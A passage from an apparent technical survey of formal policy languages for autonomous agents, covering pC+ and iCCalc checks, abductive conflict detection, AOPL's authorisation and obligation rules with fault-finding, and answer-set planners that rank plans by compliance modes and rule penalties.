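Craven uses a variant of the second set to illustrate what iCCalc can check. The man may again enter the woman's room, and the woman is obliged to move anticlockwise whenever she is in the top-right room. An agent-specific norm also makes a transition red for the man if he is in the same room as the woman and doesn't move. Unless stated otherwise, the coherence constraint applies, so a transition that is red for any agent is also red for the system.

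The man can move anticlockwise four times in a row without passing through a red state. iCCalc finds 36 runs of four such moves with only green states. In all of them, he ends up following the woman round the square and entering each room just as she leaves it. Many of the runs differ only in refused requests, and without these duplicates there are 15.

Other queries compare the system's norms with the man's. Craven reports 14 transitions that are red for the system but not for any agent. In each, the man walks into the room where the woman is and she stays there. His own norm says nothing about entering, so either that norm needs extending or the designer must accept that some bad steps are nobody's breach. (The number 14 ignores the woman's obligation. If she has to request a move out of the top-right room, 11 remain.)

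The opposite mismatch appears when the coherence constraint is switched off. In 13 transitions the man breaks his norm by staying, but the transition is green for the system because the state was already red. Craven suggests that the man's norm may be too strict. In nine of the 13, the woman leaves and the violation ends, so his staying does no harm. In the other four they remain together, and his breach of the norm is a failure that the system's colours don't show.

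The woman's obligation can also conflict with the authorisations. She always makes the required request, but the policy does not authorise it in six transitions. In three of them, the man is in the top-left room, which she would have to enter. In the other three, he is in the bottom-left room, diagonally opposite her, and the rule that she must stay put applies. There are three transitions for each position because he can request a move in either direction or request nothing. The system records six violations by the woman, but the policy is at fault because it both requires and forbids the move.

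Planning queries return plans that comply with both policies and norms. Suppose the man is in the bottom-left room and must get to the top-left, while the woman is in the bottom-right and must get to the bottom-left. Each is one clockwise step from their goal. But the man may not enter the top-left room clockwise, and the woman may not enter a room that he is in. The shortest plan therefore takes three steps, with both moving anticlockwise. Every transition in it is green for the system and for both agents.

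The remaining queries examine the policies themselves:

- *Conflicts.* iCCalc can display the answer of every named policy and find requests that one permits and another denies. There are several in this example, such as the man's request to go clockwise from the bottom-left room. They are harmless because the override operator settles them, and no combination ever gives the answer *in*.
- *Coverage gaps.* A gap is a request for which every policy in a chosen group gives *n/a*. When the woman asks to enter the man's room, for instance, no rule permits or denies it. The system refuses the request anyway, but an author who thought that a rule covered it would want to know.
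- *Comparison.* One positive policy subsumes another if it permits everything that the other permits, in every transition of the system. Adding the other's rules to it then changes nothing. For negative policies, the same definition applies to denials. No basic policy in the example subsumes another.

Comparing combined policies is harder because an answer of *n/a* or *in* can also affect the final decision. For one policy to replace another wherever it might occur, all four answers must match.

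Conflicts between named policies can also help to repair a system. When an agent's transition is red, one can check whether a named policy denied the request. If so, the combination of policies wrongly overrode the denial, and if not, a rule is missing. For the transitions where the man walks in on the woman, one would find no denial, and the missing rule is the one that Craven removed from the second set.

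### Searching backwards from a fault

In *A Formal Framework for Policy Analysis*, a 2008 technical report that predates pC+, Craven, Lobo and colleagues look for faults in policies by *abduction*, reasoning backwards from a result to assumptions that would produce it. They describe the system in the event calculus, the timeline formalism used for the contract net, and write the policies as rules of a logic program. The assumptions can be about the initial state, requests, and events outside the policy's control.

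To find a conflict, the analyst gives the program the goal that a request is both permitted and denied at the same time. The program works backward from this goal through the rules, collecting assumptions and constraints on times, and checks that each new assumption is consistent with the rest. It returns a scenario in which the conflict occurs if it finds one. If the search ends without finding one, the conflict can't arise.

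Because times are explicit, rules can easily refer to the past. In one example, Alice may delete a classified file if she notified its supplier ten minutes earlier and the supplier hasn't asked her to keep it. Given the goal of a permitted deletion, the program finds that Alice may delete the file at t₀ + 10 minutes if there is a request to notify the supplier at time t₀ and no request to keep the file. A C+ description would need extra fluents to track the waiting time.

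A larger test concerns a project meeting. The chair may appoint people as ordinary attenders, who vote, or as administrators, who can see the votes, but nobody may be both. The program found a conflict when Morris is already an administrator and Emil is the chair, because the rules both permit and deny Emil's request to make Morris an ordinary attender. In the test code the denial prevails, because the system carries out a request unless a rule denies it.

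Under that default, the rule permitting the chair to make appointments restricts nobody, because the system would carry out anyone else's request as well. In another answer that Craven and colleagues list as expected, Alessandra can see the votes after Emil has asked to make her an administrator, and the program didn't have to assume that Emil was the chair.

Both approaches include a model of the system because the rules alone may not be enough to determine whether they conflict. Suppose that a patient's main carer may read the patient's record but trainee nurses may not. These two rules conflict only if a trainee nurse can become a main carer, which the rules don't specify.

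The abductive search is guaranteed to end only if the rules avoid circular dependencies, and a rule can't depend on an action performed at the same moment. This excludes the policy under which each account may read the file only if the other isn't reading it. The prototype uses whole-number times up to a fixed maximum (15 in the sample code), so a failed search doesn't rule out a conflict after that time.

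Craven moved on from the abductive framework mainly because its rules about which policy overrides which were mixed up with the policies themselves, and it was often unclear how to write an exception. pC+ uses named policies and operators to keep the override rules separate from the policies. The abductive framework also had no norms, so there was no independent standard for judging the policies. Craven expects that pC+ policies without circular dependencies could be translated into ordinary logic programs, so that the abductive tools could be used on them too, but leaves this to future work.

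## Writing authorisation and obligation policies in AOPL

Gelfond and Lobo presented AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, in 2008. It defines the meaning of each policy by translating it into an ordinary logic program, the kind of translation that Craven left to future work. An AOPL policy determines what an agent may and must do in each state. It doesn't stop the agent from doing anything, as a pC+ policy does, but software can compare the agent's actions with those permissions and obligations.

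### The forms of statement

AOPL has four kinds of rule, and each comes in a strict and a default version:

| Kind | Strict | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | `permitted(e) if cond` | `d: normally permitted(e) if cond` |
| Prohibition | `¬permitted(e) if cond` | `d: normally ¬permitted(e) if cond` |
| Obligation | `obl(h) if cond` | `d: normally obl(h) if cond` |
| Dispensation | `¬obl(h) if cond` | `d: normally ¬obl(h) if cond` |

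Here e is an *elementary* (single) action and h is an elementary action or its negation, so `obl(¬e)` means the agent is obliged not to do e. A dispensation releases the agent from a duty. For example, an ambulance driver on an emergency call doesn't have to stop at a red light.

Each default rule has a label, d, and can have exceptions. A ninth form of statement, `prefer(d1, d2)`, makes the default d1 override the default d2 wherever the condition of d1 holds. Strict rules always override the defaults they conflict with, so they need no preferences.

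Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, give three rules for a self-driving car at an intersection I:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `r1(I): normally permitted(drive(I)) if light_color(green, I)` | The car may normally drive through on a green light |
| `r2(I): obl(stop(I)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(I)` | It must stop for people on the crossing |
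| `r3(I): ¬permitted(drive(I)) if has_sign(I, stop), ¬has_speed(0)` | It may not roll past a stop sign |

The comma means "and". If an intersection has both a green light and a stop sign, a moving car may not drive through, because r3 is strict and overrides r1, which is a default.

A strict rule has no exceptions, but an agent can still break it. Merhout and Inclezan warn against reading a strict prohibition as a *constraint* in answer set programming, which would discard every course of events in which the agent breaks the rule. A strict prohibition differs from a constraint in the same way that `not-permitted` differs from `nonexecutable`.

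### From a policy and a state to a logic program

A policy needs a description of the domain to go with it, often in AL_d. Gelfond and Lobo's own example is about military missions. An officer C can authorise a mission M or take command of it, and the AL_d description could include these laws:

`authorize_comm(C,M) causes authorized(C,M)`
`assume_comm(C,M) causes commands(C,M)`
`impossible assume_comm(C,M) if commands(C,M)`

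The domain description determines the states and transitions, which stay the same when the policy changes. The policy uses the same names for fluents and actions and adds `permitted`, `obl` and `prefer`. Other action languages, such as C+, would also work, but AL_d is convenient because one answer set solver can process both the domain and the policy.

For a policy P and a state σ, the logic program lp(P, σ) contains the fluent values of σ as facts, together with a translation of every statement in the policy:

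| AOPL statement | Logic program |
|---|---|
| `l if cond` | `l ← cond` |
| `d: normally permitted(e) if cond` | `permitted(e) ← cond, not ab(d), not ¬permitted(e)` |
| `d: normally ¬permitted(e) if cond` | `¬permitted(e) ← cond, not ab(d), not permitted(e)` |
| `prefer(d1, d2)` | `ab(d2) ← cond1`, where `cond1` is the condition of d1 |

Default obligations and dispensations follow the same pattern. The atom `ab(d)` means that the situation is abnormal for the default `d`, so the default does not apply.

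The program contains two kinds of negation. `¬permitted(e)` has to be supported by a rule, while `not permitted(e)` only means that the program has no proof of `permitted(e)`. An answer set can contain `permitted(e)`, `¬permitted(e)` or neither, but never both.

### Three officers and one mission

Gelfond and Lobo start from three rules in English, about officers, colonels and military observers. Since the rules about officers and colonels contradict each other, Gelfond and Lobo write both as defaults and add a preference for the one about colonels:

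| In English | In AOPL |
|---|---|
| An officer may not command a mission that they authorised | `d1(C,M): normally ¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)` |
| A colonel may command a mission that they authorised | `d2(C,M): normally permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)` |
| (added) The rule about colonels takes priority | `prefer(d2(C,M), d1(C,M))` |
| A military observer may never authorise a mission | `¬permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) if observer(C)` |

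Suppose that Vega is a colonel and has authorised mission m. With these values filled in, the first three statements become:

`¬permitted(assume_comm(vega,m)) ← authorized(vega,m), not ab(d1(vega,m)), not permitted(assume_comm(vega,m))`
`permitted(assume_comm(vega,m)) ← colonel(vega), not ab(d2(vega,m)), not ¬permitted(assume_comm(vega,m))`
`ab(d1(vega,m)) ← colonel(vega)`

Vega is a colonel, so the third rule yields `ab(d1(vega,m))`, which blocks the first rule. Nothing else supports a prohibition and nothing makes d2 abnormal, so the second rule yields a permission.

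Now add two captains, Novak, who also authorised the mission, and Okoye, who didn't. For Novak the condition of d2 fails, so d1 remains in force and yields a prohibition. For Okoye both conditions fail. The program has a single answer set, which contains the facts about the state and these three conclusions:

`ab(d1(vega,m))`
`permitted(assume_comm(vega,m))`
`¬permitted(assume_comm(novak,m))`

If the author leaves out the `prefer` statement, nothing blocks d1 for Vega, and each default applies as long as the other doesn't. The program then has two answer sets, one permitting Vega to take command and the other forbidding it.

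Gelfond and Lobo call a policy *consistent* if lp(P, σ) has at least one answer set for every state σ, and *categorical* if it has exactly one for every state. Without the preference, the mission policy is consistent but not categorical.

### Degrees of compliance

An *event* ⟨σ, a⟩ is a state σ together with the set a of elementary actions that happen in it. A program *entails* a conclusion if all its answer sets contain it. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, restates Gelfond and Lobo's definitions as follows:

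| The event is | if |
|---|---|
| strongly compliant with the authorisations | lp(P, σ) entails `permitted(e)` for every e in a |
| weakly compliant with the authorisations | lp(P, σ) entails `¬permitted(e)` for no e in a |
| non-compliant with the authorisations | lp(P, σ) entails `¬permitted(e)` for every e in a |
| compliant with the obligations | a contains every e for which lp(P, σ) entails `obl(e)`, and no e for which it entails `obl(¬e)` |

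Strong compliance requires an express permission, whereas weak compliance only requires the absence of a prohibition. The three officers show the difference:

| Who takes command | Conclusion about permission | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Vega | permitted | strongly and weakly compliant |
| Okoye | none | only weakly compliant |
| Novak | not permitted | non-compliant |

Inclezan proves that in a consistent policy, every strongly compliant elementary action is also weakly compliant. Distinguishing Okoye's case from Vega's requires a further category. Inclezan calls an action *underspecified* in a state if no answer set contains either conclusion about it. This corresponds to the answer *n/a* in pC+, except that pC+ then refuses the request.

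Weak compliance also covers a more doubtful case, where the policy contains an applicable rule against the action. Without the `prefer` statement, only one of the two answer sets forbids Vega to take command. The program therefore doesn't entail the prohibition, and Vega's taking command is weakly compliant.

The example also contains a small mistranslation. The English rule lets colonels command missions that they authorised, but the condition of d2 is only `colonel(C)`, so d2 also expressly permits a colonel to command a mission that he or she didn't authorise. Read literally, the English rules don't cover this case, and adding `authorized(C,M)` to the condition of d2 would make the colonel's command of the mission underspecified. Both versions forbid the same actions, so checking only for violations wouldn't reveal the difference.

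### Several actions at once

Published definitions of non-compliance differ for steps that contain more than one action. The 2023 definition requires every action in the step to be forbidden, while the one in an earlier article, *APIA* (Meyer and Inclezan, 2021), requires only one forbidden action. (This is John Meyer, not the John-Jules Meyer who defined prohibition through violations.) Suppose that in a single step Novak takes command of the mission, which is forbidden, and salutes, which the policy expressly permits. The step is non-compliant under the 2021 definition, but under the 2023 definition it is neither strongly compliant, weakly compliant nor non-compliant.

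The 2021 definition is safer for checking an agent, because under the other definition an agent could keep a forbidden action out of the non-compliant category by doing something harmless at the same time. The word "every" also causes a problem when the agent does nothing. The set a is then empty, so any condition of the form "for every e in a" holds trivially, and doing nothing is both strongly compliant and non-compliant.

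In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) keep the word "every" and accept that some steps with several actions fall outside all the categories. Classifying each elementary action separately avoids this problem.

### Prohibitions and duties to refrain

In nC+, an obligation is an abbreviation for a prohibition of the opposite. AOPL has no such link, so `¬permitted(e)` doesn't imply `obl(¬e)` or the other way round. Tummala and Inclezan believe that Gelfond and Lobo wanted to allow for different interpretations. An author who wants the link can add it with two rules for each action:

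`¬permitted(e) if obl(¬e)`
`obl(¬e) if ¬permitted(e)`

Without some such link, a policy can oblige an agent to do e and forbid e in the same state, and the program still has an answer set. Craven and colleagues call this a *modality conflict*. Meyer and Inclezan exclude it with two constraints, which remove any answer set containing such a clash:

`← obl(e), ¬permitted(e)`
`← obl(¬e), permitted(e)`

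They also change the translation of defaults, so that a default gives way to an opposing obligation. The default prohibition, for example, becomes:

`¬permitted(e) ← cond, not ab(d), not permitted(e), not obl(e)`

Suppose Novak's superior orders Novak to command the mission, and a strict rule makes such orders binding. Under the original translation, Novak is both obliged to take command and forbidden to. Under the new one, d1 no longer applies because of the obligation, and taking command becomes underspecified, so Novak can obey the order without breaking a rule. Whether this is the right result depends on why d1 exists. If it is meant to stop officers from commanding missions they approved themselves, the order defeats that purpose, and the person who wrote the policy may never notice.

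### Making the rules into data

Inclezan's 2023 framework leaves such decisions to the policy's author and instead points out the rules that clash. It starts from a literal encoding of the military rules, with a fourth rule about orders:

`s1(C,M): ¬permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if authorized(C,M)`
`s2(C,M): permitted(assume_comm(C,M)) if colonel(C)`
`s3(C,M): ¬permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) if observer(C)`
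`s4(C,M): obl(assume_comm(C,M)) if ordered_by_superior(C,M)`

All four are strict, as their English wording suggests. Gelfond and Lobo turned the first two into defaults. Inclezan objects that the person encoding a policy may know less about the domain than the person who wrote it, and that such repairs don't scale to large policies.

In the state where Vega is a colonel and has authorised the mission, lp(P, σ) has no answer set, because s1 and s2 contradict each other. A program without answer sets entails everything, so by the definitions every action in this state is both permitted and forbidden, including actions that have nothing to do with Vega. The solver reports that there is no answer set but doesn't identify the two rules responsible.

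The framework therefore *reifies* the rules, which means that it represents each rule as an object that other rules can refer to. For Vega, the rule about colonels becomes five facts:

`rule(s2(vega,m))`
`type(s2(vega,m), strict)`
`head(s2(vega,m), permitted(assume_comm(vega,m)))`
`mbr(b(s2(vega,m)), colonel(vega))`
`text(s2(vega,m), "A colonel is allowed to command a mission they authorized.")`

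The term `b(r)` stands for the condition, or *body*, of rule r, and `mbr` lists the members of that condition. The last fact links the rule to the English sentence it came from. Strict rules, which have no labels in the original language, need them here too.

A fixed set of general rules, the same for every policy, then works out which policy rules apply. A strict rule applies whenever its condition holds:

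`holds(R) ← type(R, strict), holds(b(R))`

A default also requires that the opposite of its head doesn't hold and that no preferred default switches it off. In the version of the policy with defaults, for example, the general rule comes down to this for d1 and Vega:

`holds(d1(vega,m)) ← holds(b(d1(vega,m))), not holds(permitted(assume_comm(vega,m))), not holds(ab(d1(vega,m)))`

If a rule applies, its head holds. Under a further rule, a condition holds if the number of its members equals the number of them that hold in the state.

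In the reified program, permissions and prohibitions appear only inside `holds`. The atoms `holds(permitted(e))` and `holds(¬permitted(e))` are simply two different facts, so an answer set can contain both. A contradiction in the policy therefore no longer destroys the answer set, and further rules can examine it. (The article states that the answer sets of the original and the reified program correspond one to one. This can only be true where the original program has an answer set.)

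Tummala and Inclezan added time steps to the encoding, so that a program can follow a whole run, and wrote the first automatic translator from AOPL into it. Their example of a difficult rule is a speed limit for the road from L1 to L2:

`r1(L1,L2,S,S1): normally ¬permitted(drive(L1,L2,S)) if speed_limit(L1,L2,S1), S > S1+5, S1 < 55`

Solvers don't accept a comparison such as `S > S1+5` inside a condition in a fact, so the translator writes `gt(S, S1+5)` and separate rules define `gt`. The action `drive(L1,L2,S)` doesn't include the speed limit S1, so the translator takes the possible values of S1 from `speed_limit`. The same policy normally permits driving on a green light, and a `prefer` statement gives the speeding rule priority. Without that statement, the policy wouldn't determine whether speeding through a green light is permitted.

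### Four kinds of fault

One added rule detects inconsistencies, in which two policy rules both apply but one permits an action and the other forbids it. Its conclusion has the form `inconsistency(E,R1,R2)`, where E is the action, R1 the rule that permits it and R2 the rule that forbids it.

In the state with Vega, s2 applies because `colonel(vega)` holds, and s1 applies because `authorized(vega,m)` holds. The answer set therefore contains:

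`inconsistency(assume_comm(vega,m), s2(vega,m), s1(vega,m))`

Further rules look up the English text of both policy rules and list the facts that made each one apply. The author then sees that the sentence about colonels clashes with the sentence about officers when a colonel has authorised the mission. The author can turn the two rules into defaults with a preference, or add an exception for colonels to the first rule.

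**Silence.** To test whether an action is underspecified in a state, one adds two constraints to the reified program that reject any answer set concluding that the action is permitted or that it is not. If an answer set remains, the policy is silent. To explain the silence, the program reports that the policy has no authorisation rules about the action or, if it has some, lists each rule's unmet conditions. For Okoye taking command, these are `authorized(okoye,m)` for rule s1 and `colonel(okoye)` for rule s2.

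A policy's silence about an action can be harmless, but an agent that prefers explicitly permitted actions may never choose one that the policy's author forgot to permit. In the military example, s3 forbids observers to authorise missions, but no rule permits anyone else to authorise them. Authorising a mission is therefore underspecified for every officer who isn't an observer. The author probably didn't intend this and would be unlikely to spot it by rereading the rules, because people normally take a ban on observers to imply that others may authorise missions.

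An action is ambiguous in a state if some answer sets permit it and all the others forbid it. Inclezan assumes that the conditions of policy rules don't mention `permitted` or `obl`. The state therefore determines which conditions hold, so strict rules can't cause an ambiguity. The cause must be two opposing defaults whose conditions both hold, with no preference between them. The framework returns such pairs. For the version of the mission policy with defaults but without the preference, it would return d2 and d1 for Vega.

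**Clashes between authorisations and obligations.** The framework sorts these by urgency, with 1 as the most urgent:

| Level | The policy concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `obl(e)` and `¬permitted(e)` | Novak, who authorised the mission, receives an order to command it |
| 2 | `obl(¬e)` and `permitted(e)` | Vega may command the mission, but a further rule obliges Vega not to |
| 3 | `obl(e)`, and nothing about permission | Okoye, who didn't authorise the mission, receives the order |

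Level 1 is the only level where the agent cannot comply, because Novak breaks s1 by taking command and s4 by refusing. At level 2 Vega can decline, and at level 3 Okoye can obey the order. Compliance is also impossible when a policy entails both `obl(e)` and `obl(¬e)`. These two conclusions don't logically contradict each other, so Inclezan defines a separate notion, a *conflicting* obligation policy, for this case.

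Several of the printed rules need correcting before they will run. For example, answer set solvers reject the rule that retrieves the texts for an ambiguity and the rule for level 3, because each has a variable in the head that the body doesn't restrict. Inclezan left a user-friendly implementation to future work.

### What the fault checks depend on

Each check concerns one action in one state. To examine a whole policy, one has to repeat it for all states, or let the solver choose the state as well. The domain description determines which states there are, and so it also determines whether a policy is consistent. For example, the description could contain a static law under which authorising a mission cancels any order to command it:

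`¬ordered_by_superior(C,M) if authorized(C,M)`

No state would then meet both conditions behind Novak's dilemma, so the clash would disappear without any change to the policy. The checks can also report a clash in a state that the laws allow but that no run from the actual starting point reaches.

The checks also compare only rules about the same elementary action. Suppose another rule obliges the self-driving car to drive on when an ambulance is behind it. If pedestrians are crossing in front of the car at that moment, it must both drive and stop. But `obl(drive(I))` and `obl(stop(I))` are about different actions, so none of the checks detects a conflict. An AL_d law with `impossible` can express the domain fact that the car can't do both. To find the conflict, one has to check with the solver whether any step possible in this state fulfils all the obligations.

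### AOPL and permission laws compared

This last kind of conflict is easier to see with permission laws. They colour whole transitions, so two duties that can't both be met turn every transition from the state red, whether or not they concern the same action. The two approaches differ in several other ways:

| | Permission laws in (C+)++ and nC+ | AOPL |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that no rule mentions | green | underspecified |
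| Exceptions | mostly written into the condition of the law | defaults and preferences |
| What a norm can be about | states, actions and combinations of actions | single actions |
| Forbidden outcomes | the green-green-green constraint forbids the steps that lead to them | the author has to forbid the actions that lead to them |
| Obligations | abbreviations for prohibitions | a separate kind of rule |

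AOPL handles exceptions better than permission laws do, because the author can add one with a default and a preference, without changing the existing rules. With permission laws, the author has to edit the general law's condition for each exception. However, state permission laws and the shorter action permission laws can't contradict each other or leave the colour of a step undecided, so they need no checks for inconsistency or ambiguity. Craven's override operator falls somewhere between the two approaches. It gives one whole policy priority over another, while `prefer` relates two individual defaults.

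A separate category for actions that the policy neither permits nor forbids is also an advantage over the green default, because an action the author forgot to forbid is classed as underspecified unless another rule permits it. But harmless actions that nobody thought to permit are also classed as underspecified, and in a large domain the author may have to read through a long list of them.

Norms about states are AOPL's weak point. AOPL has no rule that forbids a state, so in the two-room example the author has to work out which moves would leave the woman alone with one of the men. If exactly one person moves in each step, this is easy, because the two men must not separate:

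`¬permitted(move(a)) if together(a,b)`
`¬permitted(move(b)) if together(a,b)`

If `together` is a defined fluent of AL_d that is true when both men are in the same room, these rules forbid exactly the eight transitions that the green-green-green constraint makes red. But they fail once several people can move at the same time. The men could then leave together without breaking the norm about states, but the rules would still forbid each man's move. An AOPL policy permits or forbids each elementary action according to the state in which it happens, and the program lp(P, σ) contains no information about what else happens in the same step. A ban on drinking and driving at the same time has the same problem, unless the domain description includes a fluent that records the drinking.

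In AOPL, two steps with the same starting state and the same actions always get the same classification, whatever their outcomes. This is close to what Sergot required of norms for individual agents. Luck therefore can't affect whether an agent complies. For example, AOPL can't express a rule that a builder's unsafe work breaks only if there is an accident.

Merhout and Inclezan also compare AOPL with two other approaches. Classical deontic logic treats obligation and permission as operators governed by axioms, but it is largely static and doesn't run directly on a computer. Pedro Cabalar's work builds such operators into the foundations of answer set programming. AOPL is simpler as a logic, since `permitted` and `obl` are ordinary predicates. Merhout and Inclezan chose it because it lets people write policies at a higher level than answer set programs allow.

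### Drafting rules from written text

Language models can now draft rules of this general kind, though the closest examples use other logic programming languages. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a simpler relative of answer set programming common in database research. Users can write a policy in Datalog or have an off-the-shelf language model translate it from ordinary language. The translation has no formal guarantee, since the model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support, or get a condition wrong. One check therefore compares each generated rule with the requirement it should express. Automatic analyses then look for contradictions, redundant rules and surprising conditions under which the policy allows an action.

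*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) prompts a model to translate traffic rules into Prolog in four stages. The model first identifies who does what in the rule and whether the rule expresses a duty, a permission or a prohibition. It then describes in plain language the situation the rule assumes, such as a road marking that makes overtaking illegal. Next, it maps the result to logical predicates and briefly explains how they relate to the original rule. Finally, it writes the code.

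The military example shows why such translations need both kinds of check. Comparing s1 with its English sentence reveals no error, and its contradiction with s2 appears only when a program examines the rules together. Rule d2 is missing a condition, so it also covers colonels who didn't authorise the mission. The fault-finding framework doesn't report this error because the policy with d2 is consistent and gives a definite answer about Vega, so finding it requires comparing the rule with its English sentence.

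## Planning within a policy

Gelfond and Lobo designed AOPL for judging what agents have already done. An agent can also consult the policy beforehand, when choosing how to reach its goal. The simplest method is to require compliance at every step, as in the query that found a three-step plan for Craven's man and woman in the four rooms. But if every route to the goal breaks a rule, the agent has no plan. Since 2021, Inclezan and colleagues at Miami University in Ohio have built planners that compare plans by how well they comply, and some are designed to allow plans that break rules. All use AOPL policies and the answer set solver clingo.

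### From one action to a whole plan

Meyer and Inclezan (2021) based APIA on AIA, an architecture for agents that keep to a goal and a plan from one step to the next. In each round, the agent interprets its observations, picks an action, attempts it and observes the result. A designer using AIA could either leave rules out or describe forbidden actions as impossible.

APIA adds fluents that record how well a plan has complied so far. Two of them, for authorisations, start out true, and each action `a` of the agent can make them false:

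`a causes ¬auth_compliance(strong) if not permitted(a)`
`a causes ¬auth_compliance(weak) if ¬permitted(a)`

Both fluents are inertial, and no action makes them true again. A plan with a single underspecified action is therefore not strongly compliant, and a plan with a single forbidden action is not even weakly compliant. Two similar fluents record whether the agent has met all its obligations to perform actions and to refrain from them.

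The controller, the person in charge of the agent, then sets a minimum level of compliance. For every fluent `f` of the environment, `policy_compliant(f)` is true if `f` holds and the plan has stayed at or above that level. If Alice is to greet Bob within the rules, her goal is `policy_compliant(greeted_by(bob,alice))` instead of `greeted_by(bob,alice)`, and the planner needs no change. Only future actions count, so an agent that once had to break a rule can still make compliant plans.

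An agent can also waive a rule. If it performs `ignore_not_permitted(a)` together with `a`, the lack of a permission has no effect on the compliance fluents in that step, and `ignore_neg_permitted(a)` does the same for a prohibition. The six settings for authorisations differ in which of these waivers the agent may use and whether the planner keeps their number as low as possible:

| Setting | Underspecified actions | Forbidden actions |
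|---|---|---|
| paranoid | never | never |
| cautious | only if necessary | never |
| subordinate | freely | never |
| best effort | only if necessary | only if necessary |
| subordinate when possible | freely | only if necessary |
| utilitarian | freely | freely |

An agent has five settings for obligations. It can always honour them, honour them where possible, or ignore them. It can also be strict about duties to refrain and flexible about duties to act, or the other way round.

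When an authorisation conflicts with an obligation in APIA, a strict rule overrides a default. Two conflicting defaults give two answer sets, so the policy is ambiguous. Two conflicting strict rules leave no answer set, whether or not the agent performs the action they govern. Such a conflict in the present state therefore leaves the agent without any plan, even one unrelated to that action.

Meyer and Inclezan's examples take place in an office with four rooms in a row, with Alice in the first and Bob in the last. Alice's stored plan is to walk through three doors and greet Bob. The policy permits greeting people who aren't busy, and busy people if one has knocked first. When Alice reaches the third room, she sees that Bob has started working, so greeting him without knocking is now underspecified. A utilitarian Alice greets him anyway, while a paranoid or best-effort Alice makes a new plan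 and knocks first.

In a variant, Bob is Alice's supervisor, and a strict rule forbids greeting a busy supervisor, so knocking no longer helps. The paranoid Alice gives up and waits for something to change, while the best-effort Alice uses both waivers to greet him. Meyer and Inclezan report no run times for these examples.

### Trading compliance against length

Harders and Inclezan (2023), in *Plan Selection Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, introduced *behaviour modes*, which rank plans by several measures. Agents in Safe and Normal modes never break a rule. Safe mode gives priority to expressly permitted actions, then to shorter plans, and Normal mode reverses this order. Risky mode ranks plans only by length, shortest first.

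Inclezan, Harders and Tummala (2024), in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, let controllers define modes of their own in a small language. A mode consists of hard requirements, such as "no forbidden actions", and an ordered list of measures to maximise or minimise. A later measure only breaks ties in the earlier ones. Five modes come ready-made:

| Mode | Hard requirements | Measures, most important first |
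|---|---|---|
| paranoid | only expressly permitted actions; no breached obligations; no clashes between the two | short plan |
| cautious | no forbidden actions; no breached obligations | high share of permitted actions; few clashes; short plan |
| pragmatic | same as cautious | short plan; high share of permitted actions; few clashes |
| lazy | no breached obligations | low share of forbidden actions; short plan; high share of permitted actions |
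| non-conforming | none | short plan |

Inclezan and colleagues illustrate the modes with six rooms and an agent that wants to get from room 1 to room 3. The route through rooms 4, 5 and 6 takes four steps, all expressly permitted. The route through room 2 takes two steps, at least one of which is underspecified. Paranoid and cautious agents take the long route, and agents in the other three modes take the short one.

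Judging plans by their share of permitted or forbidden actions, rather than the number, can make them longer. In one test, the cautious agent took ten steps where the pragmatic agent needed four, because it made a detour to unlock a door. Unlocking doors is expressly permitted, so the detour raised its share of permitted actions. Inclezan and colleagues compare this to looking for an award for good behaviour. Worse, the definition of the lazy mode means that an agent facing an unavoidable violation will pad its plan with harmless steps, because one forbidden action is 50% of a two-step plan but 10% of a ten-step plan. Counting forbidden actions would avoid this.

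A second test domain, with traffic rules for a self-driving car, exposed two more problems. The paranoid mode found no plan in any of the eleven scenarios, because traffic rules mostly list what drivers may not do and seldom expressly permit anything. Some cautious and pragmatic agents drove at 5 miles per hour where the limit was 25, because this broke no rule and added no steps, and the modes did not take time into account.

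### Switching modes during a task

A controller may want an agent to follow the rules until an emergency arises. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) lets the controller change the agent's behavior mode at a chosen step. The program keeps the steps already taken as fixed facts and replans the rest under the new mode, whose rules don't apply to those steps. The agent doesn't know in advance that its mode may change.

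Their example is a mining robot on a grid of nine squares, each with a low, medium or high risk. The robot has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order:

`obl(¬collect(silver)) if ¬has_ore(gold)`
`obl(¬collect(iron)) if ¬has_ore(silver)`

In Safe mode, further rules oblige the robot not to move to squares of medium or high risk. In Normal mode, it has to avoid only high-risk squares, and in Risky mode it ignores the risk and the order of collection. In one scenario, the full task takes 14 steps in Safe mode, 12 in Normal mode and 7 in Risky mode. A robot that starts in Safe mode and switches to Normal at step 3 and to Risky at step 7 takes 10 steps.

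In another scenario, the silver is on a medium-risk square. If the whole task were a single goal, a Safe robot would have no plan, so Glaze and Inclezan make each ore a subgoal. The robot collects the gold, then waits until the controller changes its mode.

The printed program for Normal mode probably contains a mistake. It ranks a high share of underspecified actions above a high share of permitted ones, which contradicts the description of the mode. The mistake does not affect the mine example, because no rule there expressly permits anything.

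Glaze and Inclezan also built a graphical interface and asked six people to try it. On average they gave it 5 out of 5 for how easy it was to change modes and 4.5 for how well they understood the plans.

### Penalties for individual rules

A Risky agent that needs to break one minor rule has no reason to respect the others. In *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, Tummala (2023) proposed giving each violation one to three points and preferring the plan with the lowest total, except in emergencies such as saving a life. This first version was a research plan without experiments, though Tummala had chosen two test domains, a delivery drone and a self-driving car.

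The full version, by Tummala and Inclezan, adds one form of statement to AOPL, `penalty(r,p) if cond`. It means that breaking rule `r` costs `p` points where the condition holds. For the rule against exceeding a speed limit below 55 miles per hour by more than 5, with S as the speed and S1 as the limit, there are three such statements:

`penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 1) if S-S1 < 10`
`penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 2) if S-S1 >= 10, S-S1 < 20`
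`penalty(r1(L1,L2,S,S1), 3) if S-S1 >= 20`

The planner adds a rule's points at every step where the rule applies and the agent breaks it. The agent can break a rule by performing a forbidden action, omitting an obligatory one, or performing one that it must refrain from. If an action breaks two rules, the planner adds the points for both, whereas Harders and Inclezan's framework counts it as one non-compliant action. The output lists each broken rule with its step and its points.

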